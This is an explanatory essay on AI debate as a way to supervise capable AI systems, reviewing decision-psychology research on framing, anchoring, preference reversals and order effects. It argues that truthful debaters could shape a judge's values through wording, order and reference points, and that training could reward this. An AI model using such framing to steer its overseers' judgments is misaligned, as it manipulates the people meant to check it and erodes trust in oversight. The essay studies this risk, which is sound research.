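# Constructed preferences and framing effects in AI debate about values

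## How AI debate works and what changes when the question is about values

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Both systems then learn from the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* because the usual practice, having people rate an AI system's behavior, fails when the behavior is too complicated for a person to follow. They reasoned that if a rival system pointed out flaws, the person might have to settle only one small disputed point.

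A factual question has an answer before the debate starts. When the question is about what is better or worse, the judge's decision also depends on their preferences, and psychologists who study decision making have found that people often form preferences as they are being asked for them. A debate about values may therefore influence the judge's preferences even if neither AI system says anything false.

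### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The systems then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reviews the whole exchange and picks a winner. The judge can simply be told to reward whichever system said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each system only to raise its own chance of winning.

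The rules of AI debate don't force either system to lie. A system can give the same answer as its rival, whereas in a school debate someone has to defend the weaker side. Irving and colleagues also point out that a trained system only needs to state its answer, without going on to debate it. Because the debates are used for training, whatever swayed judges then can show up later in answers that no opponent challenges.

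Debate depends on what "AI Safety via Debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the hope is that both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy. The paper treats the claim as an empirical one, which might be true in one setting and false in another.

Their test of debate was small. Two players, one honest and one required to lie, saw an image of a handwritten digit. Each named a digit, then they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it was shown six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. People who played a similar game informally,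 arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, also found it very hard to lie. Results from ordinary argument in front of human judges are less reassuring. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

All of these questions have known answers. Irving and colleagues concede that a reader could accept the cat-and-dog result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

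### How one debate can stand for all of them

Each statement in a debate allows many replies, and each reply many more, so the possible debates on a question form a branching tree too large for anyone to read. An actual debate follows a single path through this tree, which might be enough to judge the question, as the board game Go illustrates. The best opening move in Go depends on every game that could follow, but an amateur can learn something about which move is best from one game between two strong players, because a player who saw a better line would have taken it.

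Irving and colleagues give a tidier case with prime numbers. Alice, the first debater, states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, a range far too long to check, and how many of them fall in the lower half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. She splits that half the same way, Bob picks again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge can catch a false total with that one test and some addition and subtraction, so Alice is safe only if she starts with the true count.

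Stated generally, let H be the judge: a fixed, fast procedure that takes the question q and the statements and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Alice wins a two-statement debate when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has a statement x that survives every reply y. With more alternating turns, up to some polynomial in the length of the question, optimal play can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge alone could decide only what it can work through quickly. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since people are not error-free procedures.

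Any fixed H gives the game a best line of play, even an H that describes a suggestible person. The path that strong debaters choose is then good evidence about which answer wins across the whole tree, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is right. In the prime example the winning answer is also right, because a number is prime or composite however the debaters reached it. When the last disputed point is something the judge prefers, it takes a separate argument to show that the preference doesn't depend on the route the debaters took.

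### Alaska or Bali

The standard example is a debate about where to go on vacation. In the 2018 version, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. A passport office could check both of these claims. The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. A debater who changes their answer partway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

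Irving and colleagues add that if the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough, since Bob can beat every opening except the best one. This assumes that the rankings are consistent. Suppose a judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii. Bob then has a winning reply to every opening, because no destination is best.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) continues the example differently. Red, arguing for Alaska, objects that Bali is far too hot. Blue, arguing for Bali, answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." Red says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, but loses the debate when Blue replies that it is January.

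Blue wins the argument for Bali with the line about the judge's own preferences. The point about January may seem decisive, and the judge can confirm it with a calendar, but it only rules out the warm Alaskan summer. The judge is still left with one place that is too hot and another that is too cold. Blue uses the line about preferences the way Bob used the expedited passport, as a fact that cancels an objection.

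The judge might check Blue's statement by remembering earlier vacations, perhaps, or by imagining a sticky night and a freezing one and comparing them. Irving and Askell stipulate that the assistant knows people's values, so within the example Blue is reporting something it has learned. Without that stipulation, Blue's statement could just as well be a suggestion. A judge who had never weighed the two discomforts might agree with it, but might equally have agreed with Red if Red had first pointed out that one can always put on another sweater. Neither debater would have lied in either case, and once the judge agrees with Blue's statement, it is in a sense true.

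A factual question, such as how long an expedited passport takes, depends only on how the world is. A value question, such as whether a week of cold is worse than a week of heat, stays open after everyone has agreed on the facts. Mixed questions depend on both facts and values. Most of what anybody would ask an assistant is mixed, including the vacation question and another example from the 2018 paper, whether a company should interview a candidate called Eve. A single statement can also be mixed. In the larger tree of vacation arguments that Irving and Askell draw, the objection "That costs too much" combines a fact about the price with a judgment that it is too high. Another statement in the tree, that there are no larger considerations, is entirely a judgment of weight.

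Irving and Askell doubt that anyone can separate facts from values cleanly when training a system. They would want a system to learn to rate various statements as "better", including that rain falls from clouds, that rain is good for plants and that many people dislike rain. The last is a fact about values, and a survey could check it. A claim about what a particular judge prefers has the same grammatical form, but the main way to check it is to ask the judge, who is still deciding.

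A debater may also argue that the question has no confident answer. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. To rebut this, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks can be compared with some advantage of Alaska, so the debate would again depend on the judge's preferences.

### What would make a verdict right

A verdict about values can be accurate only if there is a standard to judge it against. Irving and Askell propose the answer a person would give if they had learned to avoid their own biases, had access to all the world's knowledge, and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgments and principles fit together. Irving and Askell expect that people would still disagree with one another in this state. In those cases, they would have an AI system choose an action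 that is reasonable regardless of the disagreement, or return the question to humans for more deliberation.

Irving and Askell are not sure that the answer a person would give without errors is well defined for actual people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and they note that moral judgment comes from a messy combination of brain areas in which reasoning plays a limited part. If there is no such inner agent, removing a person's errors may not leave a single answer. Irving and Askell reply that debating to convince a judge makes sense even when the judge relies on intuition and emotion. Debate does make sense as a procedure in that case, but it is still unclear what would make its verdicts correct.

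Irving and colleagues write that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate, and an experimenter can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. A judge who settles firmly is weaker evidence of success, because a judge can also settle firmly on whatever came up first.

Much then depends on the judge. Irving and Askell conjecture that debate acts as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but will adjust once a debater exposes the bias, debate makes them less biased and lets them follow arguments they would never have thought of alone. If the judge likes hearing the bias confirmed, they will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will produce more of the same. Somewhere between these two judges there would be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails. They call this only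 an intuition, since the region in between could be very wide, or the threshold could be so high for some questions that even strong judges fall short. Both papers' authors worked at OpenAI, and the announcement it published with the proposal (OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018)) had already listed value-laden questions with biased judges among the things to test.

Irving and Askell's remedy is to find or train better judges. They draw on Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study in which some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, did so for years, and did better still in teams. Even brief training in probability helped ordinary forecasters a year or two later. Irving and Askell suggest that a similar program might produce "superjudges." But Tetlock could score his forecasters because the events either happened or did not, and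 nobody can score a verdict on heat against cold that way. Researchers would have to train judges on questions with known answers and find out whether the skill carries over, which Irving and Askell list as an open question.

Debate could be tested without a full answer key. In a well-known field experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and varied whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. The name alone changed the chance of a response. No one knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name. An experimenter could run debates about such résumés and check whether changing the name changes the outcome.

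### Frames, invariance and constructed preferences

The résumé test resembles a requirement that decision researchers call invariance. According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a preference should not change with how the options are described (description invariance) or with the method of asking (procedure invariance). Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, treat it as a basic requirement of rational choice that preferences not reverse when the frame changes. People often violate invariance, but Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that people obey it when they can plainly see that it applies. A debate could help them see this, since an opponent can point out that two descriptions are equivalent.

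Here, a frame is a description of the options, and a framing effect is a change in choice that results from changing the description. "Frame" can also mean the decision-maker's own conception of the acts and outcomes, a definition that *Implications of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) quotes from Tversky and Kahneman. A debater controls only the description of the options, not how the decision-maker conceives of them.

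Equivalence frames describe the same facts in logically interchangeable ways, such as 200 people saved or 400 dead out of 600. The encyclopedia entry *Equivalence and emphasis frames* also includes changes of units, such as daily against yearly totals or cents against dollars. Emphasis frames stress different considerations, each of which may be relevant. *Framing Theory* takes this distinction from the political scientists Chong and Druckman. For example, one speaker treats an extremist rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. In the vacation example, sticky nights and extra sweaters would be emphasis frames. An opponent can answer an emphasis frame only with a rival emphasis, because there is no equivalence to expose.

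A reference point is the situation a person compares an outcome with when judging it a gain or a loss. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, found that people tend to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and seek it when they look like losses, so a debater who changes the reference point may change the judge's choice. For example, a judge who already expects to go to Bali might see Alaska's cold as a loss.

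A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the task brings to mind, rather than one retrieved from a stored ranking. Slovic begins with a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Tversky and Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that preferences already exist, like body temperature, but people may misreport them. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks this third view best fits the evidence, including experiments in which people chose one gamble and then set a higher price on the other. His claim concerns choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Irving and Askell's hopeful account of debate is closer to the first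 view, because the debaters help a judge identify preferences the judge already has.

A verdict uncovers a preference if the judge already held it and the debate only supplied missing facts and corrected mistakes. It shapes a preference if the debate helped to create it, so that a different but equally truthful debate would have left the same judge wanting something else. Slovic quotes a similar contrast from his work with Gregory and Lichtenstein on surveys that ask what an environmental improvement is worth. They wanted survey designers to work as architects of a value, not as archaeologists digging for one. Uncovering and shaping are hard to tell apart from outside, because both shaping and a clumsy attempt to uncover an existing preference can produce a frame-dependent verdict, meaning one that would have gone the other way under an equivalent description, order or reference point.

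Shaping someone's preferences isn't necessarily wrong. Slovic also discusses the philosopher MacLean's work on informed consent in medicine. MacLean argued that if patients form their preferences while a physician explains the options, the physician is helping to construct those preferences and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. But the physician's job is to serve the patient, while a debater in training is rewarded only for winning the judge's verdict. The reward is the same whether the judge already held the preference or acquired it during the debate.

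## How preferences form while a person is being asked

A debater can help create a judge's preference only if preferences can take shape during questioning. Most of the evidence that they do comes from experiments without AI. Psychologists and economists gave people fairly simple choices, changed something that should make no difference, and counted how many answers changed. The participants usually had accurate information about their options, so the experiments are a reasonable guide to what two truthful debaters could do to a judge.

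### Gains, losses and the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the sure program. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes given as deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure program, although its outcome was the same as before. Physicians and university faculty showed the same reversal.

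Each student saw only one version, so no student gave inconsistent answers. But the two groups' answers differed by 50 percentage points, so if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their model of how people choose under risk. In the older model, expected utility, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In prospect theory, people value each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. If a gamble gives x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing, its value is

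V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y),

where v is the value a person puts on a gain or loss, and π is a decision weight that rises with the probability but does not equal it. The function v is S-shaped. It flattens out in both directions, so the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels bigger than the difference between $110 and $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. The 1981 paper describes only this shape, but in 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices among money gambles. Their median estimates were

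v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The same curve gives the right pattern for lives as well as dollars. Saving 200 people has about 38% of the value of saving 600, and the gamble offers only a one-third chance of saving 600, so the sure program is more attractive. Losing 400 people is about 70% as bad as losing 600, and the gamble carries only a two-thirds chance of losing 600, so the gamble is now more attractive. The figure of 2.25 cancels out because each version contains only gains or only losses. Decision weights have the same effect as the curve, since people tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities. The wording only has to move the reference point, so that people compare "saved" with everyone dying and "die" with everyone living.

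A reference point can also move without any change in vocabulary. Tversky and Kahneman describe a bettor who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a 15-to-1 long shot. Measured from what the bettor has now, the possible outcomes are a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. Measured from the start of the day, they are breaking even or being down $150. Both descriptions are accurate, but prospect theory predicts that people will be more willing to bet under the second, and long shots are in fact most popular in the last race of the day.

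The way a probability is described can also affect people's preferences. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told people about a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when told it worked in half of all cases. A debater could give only the more appealing description and still be telling the truth.

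In one of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problems, the framing effect disappeared when people saw the combined outcomes of their choices. Participants made two choices at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the person wins or loses. Of the participants, 73% picked the worse pair and 3% picked the better one. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined outcomes to another 86 people, all of them picked the better pair.

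One objection to the disease problem is that the two versions might not be equivalent, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. When the psychologist David Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap shrank to 59% against 43%, with about 38 people in each condition. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, repeated his procedure with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Otterbring and colleagues (2021) found the effect with both a real disease and an invented one, in one of four successful replications on record for Tversky and Kahneman's paper.

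However, the effect is probably smaller than originally reported. When the first Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 2014, the effect was about half its original size. A 2020 replication of the 1979 experiments behind prospect theory, run in 19 countries, supported most of them. But many of its results were more moderate than the originals, according to Ars Technica's *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), which attributes the difference to the small samples in the early work. This is still a good record for psychology. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people and got a significant effect in the original direction for only 15 of them. One of the 15 was another problem from the 1981 paper, which found that people are more willing to make a trip for a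 discount on a cheap item than for the same discount on an expensive one.

Researchers know less about where reference points come from. Marzilli Ericson and Fuster argued in 2011 that people measure gains and losses from what they expect to have. *Expectations as Endowments*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, which failed in 2016. So a judge who only expects to go to Bali may not feel Alaska's cold as a loss.

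### Choosing and pricing

A person's answer also depends on the form it has to take. In the 1960s, Slovic and Lichtenstein noticed that people focused mostly on the probabilities of winning and losing when they chose between gambles, but mostly on the amounts of money when they put a price on a gamble. The two researchers reasoned that they could build pairs of gambles in which people would choose one and set a higher price on the other.

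They tested this in a Las Vegas casino, among other places, and Slovic describes a typical pair of bets. The safe bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and each chip was worth 25 cents. Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. Then they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% asked more for the long shot. So did 87% of the people who had just chosen the safe bet.

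Someone who keeps to this pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a gambler prefers the safe bet but values the long shot at $4 and the safe bet at $2. An experimenter sells them the long shot for $4, swaps it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and buys the safe bet back for $2. The gambler is $2 poorer and owns no bet, so the experimenter can start again. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants accepted such a series of trades.

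The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that people behave oddly around psychologists. They added incentives, controlled for order, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of each participant, and still found many reversals.

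The cause of these reversals remained unclear until 1990. A reversal could mean that a person's preferences are circular, or that pricing and choosing give different answers about the same bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding a cash option worth an amount between the person's prices for the two bets. Someone who priced the long shot above that amount but chose the cash over the long shot had overpriced the bet. Reversals appeared at the usual rate of 40 to 50%, but only 10% of them were circular. The rest came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

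The researchers favored an explanation called compatibility, in which a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people setting one give more weight to the dollar prize. When the researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week of free movies, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility also predicts reversals in choices that don't involve gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

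Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed a broader theory, called contingent weighting, in 1988. Their best example is a choice between two highway safety programs. The first would cost $55 million, and 500 people would die on the roads each year. The second would cost $12 million, and 570 would die. Asked to choose, 67% took the first program, so they were in effect willing to spend another $43 million to save 70 more lives, or about $614,000 per life. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Someone who writes that the safer program should cost $40 million would presumably reject it at $55 million. By this test, only 4% favored the safer program.

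In the simplest form of the theory, a person doing task t values an option with attributes x₁ and x₂ as

Vₜ = aₜx₁ + bₜx₂,

where x₁ is the more important attribute, here the number of deaths. The ratio a/b is larger when the task is to choose than when it is to match. Choosing encourages people to pick whatever is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to do and easy to justify. Filling in a number makes them work out a rate of exchange.

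Preferences about public goods can also reverse depending on how people are asked. When Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, people tended to choose the cleaner air, for which there are nobler reasons, but put a higher cash value on the computer. This reversal appeared in 41% of respondents. In an AI debate, the judge hears reasons and then chooses, so contingent weighting predicts a verdict that leans toward whichever value sounds most important. The same judge might favor the other side if they had to state how much of one value they would trade for the other. Neither answer is necessarily the real preference. Slovic warns that terms like "overpricing" don't show that choice reveals a true preference.

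A related finding has held up less well. Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that when people compare a striking option with a bland one, the striking option's good points carry more weight if they are asked which to choose, and its bad points carry more weight if they are asked which to reject. Klein and colleagues repeated one of his eight problems and found no support for this. Shafir replied that a single problem was a poor test of the idea, in part because people may now value its options differently.

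### The order in which reasons come to mind

Prospect theory predicts what people will choose without describing what goes through their minds. Query theory, an attempt to fill this gap, came out of work by Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007) on the endowment effect. In a standard example of the effect, people who own a mug typically demand about twice as much money to give it up as people without one would accept instead of a mug. The usual explanation is that owners experience giving up the mug as a loss. Johnson and his colleagues proposed that people work out what the mug is worth by asking themselves a series of questions. Owners first look for reasons to keep the mug, then for reasons to prefer the money, while people without a mug start with the money. Answering the first question makes answers to the second harder to recall, so people come up with fewer of them.

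To observe this, the researchers had people type out their thoughts as they decided. In a later version of the procedure, described in *The reference dependence roots of inaction inertia*, participants enter their thoughts one at a time while considering a purchase, then go back and code each one as a reason to buy (+1), a reason not to buy (−1) or neither (0). The average code shows which way the thoughts leaned, and their order shows which side came first.

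In the 2007 mug experiments, owners and non-owners listed different reasons in a different order, and the lists predicted their prices. This alone is weak evidence that the reasons shaped the prices, because people might settle on a price first and then think of reasons to match it. But Johnson and his colleagues also controlled the order of the questions. When owners had to start with the reasons non-owners normally think of first, and non-owners with those owners normally think of first, the endowment effect disappeared. Changing the order also created a similar price gap among people who didn't own a mug.

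The same process seems to occur in the disease problem. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, had people list their thoughts while choosing between the two programs. People who read about lives saved thought of arguments for the sure program earlier and more often than people who read about deaths, which helped to explain why their choices differed. The framing therefore seems to change which argument people think of first.

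Composto, Duncan and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, offer query theory as an explanation for the same anomalies that prospect theory covers. They point out that there is no clear evidence that people react more strongly to losses emotionally, which is how many readers understand loss aversion. Two of the authors, Johnson and Elke Weber, helped develop query theory, so a test by outsiders would carry more weight. The endowment effect itself has some recent independent support, at least for one unusual good. Transparent Replications, a project that reruns newly published psychology studies, confirmed that people value useless information more once they own it, and a second experiment showed that the order of the tasks did not explain this.

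In a debate, both the judge and the debaters produce reasons. If a debater who speaks early supplies the first few, query theory predicts that the judge will find it harder to think of reasons on the other side. The opponent can supply those reasons, though, which nobody does for a person answering a questionnaire alone.

### Arbitrary starting points, consistent answers

People may also have no initial idea of how much they value something and start from whatever figure is available. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students some wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each item for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. Students with numbers in the top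 fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for students in the bottom fifth. A number that influences a later estimate in this way is called an anchor.

The students still agreed on which items were better. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the overall level of a person's prices is arbitrary but the relations between them make sense.

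One explanation is that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose a shopper would consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary bottle of wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. A price outside the range makes the decision easy, but at $25 the shopper has to decide somehow. If they say yes to the ordinary bottle, the rare bottle then has to be worth more than $25 to them, because they remember the first answer and want the second to fit. Their answers would later look like a sensible set of preferences, though a different first question could have produced a different set that was just as sensible.

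Students might have been guessing at the wine's market price, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise. After hearing a 30-second sample, some of the 132 participants were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others were asked about 50 cents, and the rest were asked neither question. Then they all set the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Everyone wanted more money for longer noises, in similar proportions. The groups' prices were no closer together after nine rounds of pricing noises and sometimes hearing them.

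Bidding in a market didn't remove the anchor's effect either. When groups of six to eight people bid against one another to be paid for listening to the noise, the bids within each group converged, but on a level that depended on the anchor the experimenter had given the group. Seeing one another's bids reassured people about that level. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the groups with a high anchor and 8 cents in those with a low one.

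The first answers mattered most. In another experiment, 44 people heard three different noises with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10, even though the most recent anchor was 10 cents for the first group and 90 cents for the second.

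Anchors may affect prices without affecting how people feel about the thing being priced. In a version of the experiment with stakes ten times as high, people whose social security numbers gave them a high anchor demanded more money to listen to the noise. But when they ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, the anchor did not affect its rank. A debater may therefore find it easier to change how much a judge would pay to avoid something than to change which of two things the judge finds worse.

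Sometimes, though, people don't know whether they like something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports experiments on experiences that people had already sampled. Students were first asked either whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry or whether they would attend if he paid them. Those asked about paying him were later more willing to attend for free. The first question suggested that a poetry reading was a treat or a chore, and the students accepted that suggestion.

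Later attempts to anchor prices have produced smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found little or no effect with ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller difference between groups, which was not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate effect on prices overall. Anchors affect factual guesses, such as the height of Mount Everest, much more reliably, and the first Many Labs project found effects on these guesses at least as large as the originals. The threefold differences in the keyboard experiment are therefore a poor guide to how much a random number usually changes what someone is willing to pay. The other half of the finding, that people try to make later answers fit earlier ones, doesn't depend on the size of the anchor's effect.

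That half may matter more for debate. A judge whose verdicts are consistent might have stable values, or might remember the first verdict and be sticking to it. An experimenter can't tell which from consistency within a single series of debates, but can by comparing judges who started from different questions.

### Options seen alone and side by side

Christopher Hsee and his colleagues found that preferences can also reverse depending on whether people see the options together or separately. Ariely and colleagues describe one of these experiments, which concerned two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. The first candidate got better ratings when people read about only one of them, but people who compared the two preferred the second.

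Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for a district, but everyone knows that a drunk-driving conviction is bad. Next to 5,000, 1,000 looks small, and people give the job numbers more weight. In a similar experiment, Hsee found that people judge the giver of a $45 scarf more generous than the giver of a $55 coat, because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 isn't much for a coat. Each person judged only one gift. Klein and colleagues replicated the gift finding, among others, on a large scale.

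Debate puts two answers side by side. In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, a single AI argues for one answer, which is closer to seeing an option alone. A judge could therefore reach different verdicts on a value question under the two methods, even if every debater and consultant were honest and equally skilled. Comparing options seems better here because it lets the judge make sense of the job figures. But people usually live with one outcome at a time. A vacationer in Bali doesn't spend the week comparing its temperature with Alaska's, and may not notice a difference that seemed important in the debate.

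### When preferences are stable

Slovic draws on results like these to argue that people construct their preferences. In difficult decisions, he argues, they use whatever methods get them to an answer. They may start from a number and adjust it, go with the most important attribute, ignore what the options have in common, or bring in a new consideration that makes one option look clearly better. He also cites the psychologist David Krantz, who suspects that people may have nothing to maximize, because they have many goals and no fixed rate of exchange between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic reused the title *The Construction of Preference* for a book they edited in 2006. It presents constructed preferences as one of the main themes of three decades of research, including the point that the cues people rely on can mislead them. Researchers disagree about whether people still have any settled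 preference to uncover if preferences are constructed this way.

Some preferences may still be stable. Even in the disease problem, up to half of the students might have given the same answer under either wording. The idea of ranges suggests that preferences are more stable when a person's range of acceptable answers is narrow, because most questions then fall outside it and neither an anchor nor a debater can shift the answer much.

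Experience can narrow the range. The economist John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports collectibles readily swapped one item for another, while inexperienced ones tended to keep whatever he had given them. The weak anchoring effects that Fudenberg and his colleagues found for ordinary goods are consistent with this, although the business students in the 2003 anchoring experiment had surely bought chocolates before and were still influenced by the anchor.

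Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, saw the results, and lost money whenever they were inconsistent. Repetition without such penalties did not help the people pricing noises. Most value questions that someone might put to an AI system are more like pricing noises than trading in those markets. A person decides once whether to move a parent into a nursing home, and no trader profits if that choice is inconsistent with their others.

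Strong prior attitudes can also protect people from framing effects, though perhaps only from some. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) described the same surcharge on an environmentally friendly option as either a tax or an offset. The word "tax" changed which reasons came to mind for Republicans, but not for Democrats. Testing only Democrats would have missed the effect.

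## How far moral judgments move with wording and order

Experiments show that moral judgments shift with wording and order, although usually by less than answers to the disease problem, and far more on some questions than on others. A random number can change the price people would pay for a cordless keyboard, which may not be surprising, since most people don't care much what one is worth. They care more about right and wrong, and they expect moral judgments to be steadier than tastes. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next, which nobody minds. Someone who condemned capital punishment one day and accepted it the next would have to explain why. If moral judgments were as steady as people expect, a debater would have trouble shaping a verdict on a moral question.

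### Trolley cases

Many of these experiments use the trolley problem, a family of imaginary cases that philosophers invented to test moral principles. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley is heading toward five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, also called Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people judge pushing much more harshly.

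Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied the wording and order of moral dilemmas. People were more willing to divert a trolley when the description mentioned saving five people than when it mentioned killing one, although everyone knew that both would happen. Order mattered in one series of problems, which all involved the same kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that the effects were "not always large nor did they always appear."

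Order can also affect judgments about ordinary wrongdoing. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, describes an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which a man sells a used car and lies to the buyer about a defect. The buyer is a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend, depending on the version. Of the people who read the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie as worse when the buyer was a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first.

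### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected academics in other fields and people outside universities, even though philosophers know the trolley problem well and look for inconsistencies for a living. Besides trolley cases, the participants judged pairs that contrasted acting with failing to act, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering them one's own. Other pairs concerned moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody.

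The order of the cases also seemed to affect the general principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing someone (Push) is worse than diverting the trolley (Switch). Among philosophers who first saw cases like Switch, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who first saw cases like Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had expected this, because people who see Push first are more likely to rate the two cases the same, and then don't need a principle that separates them.

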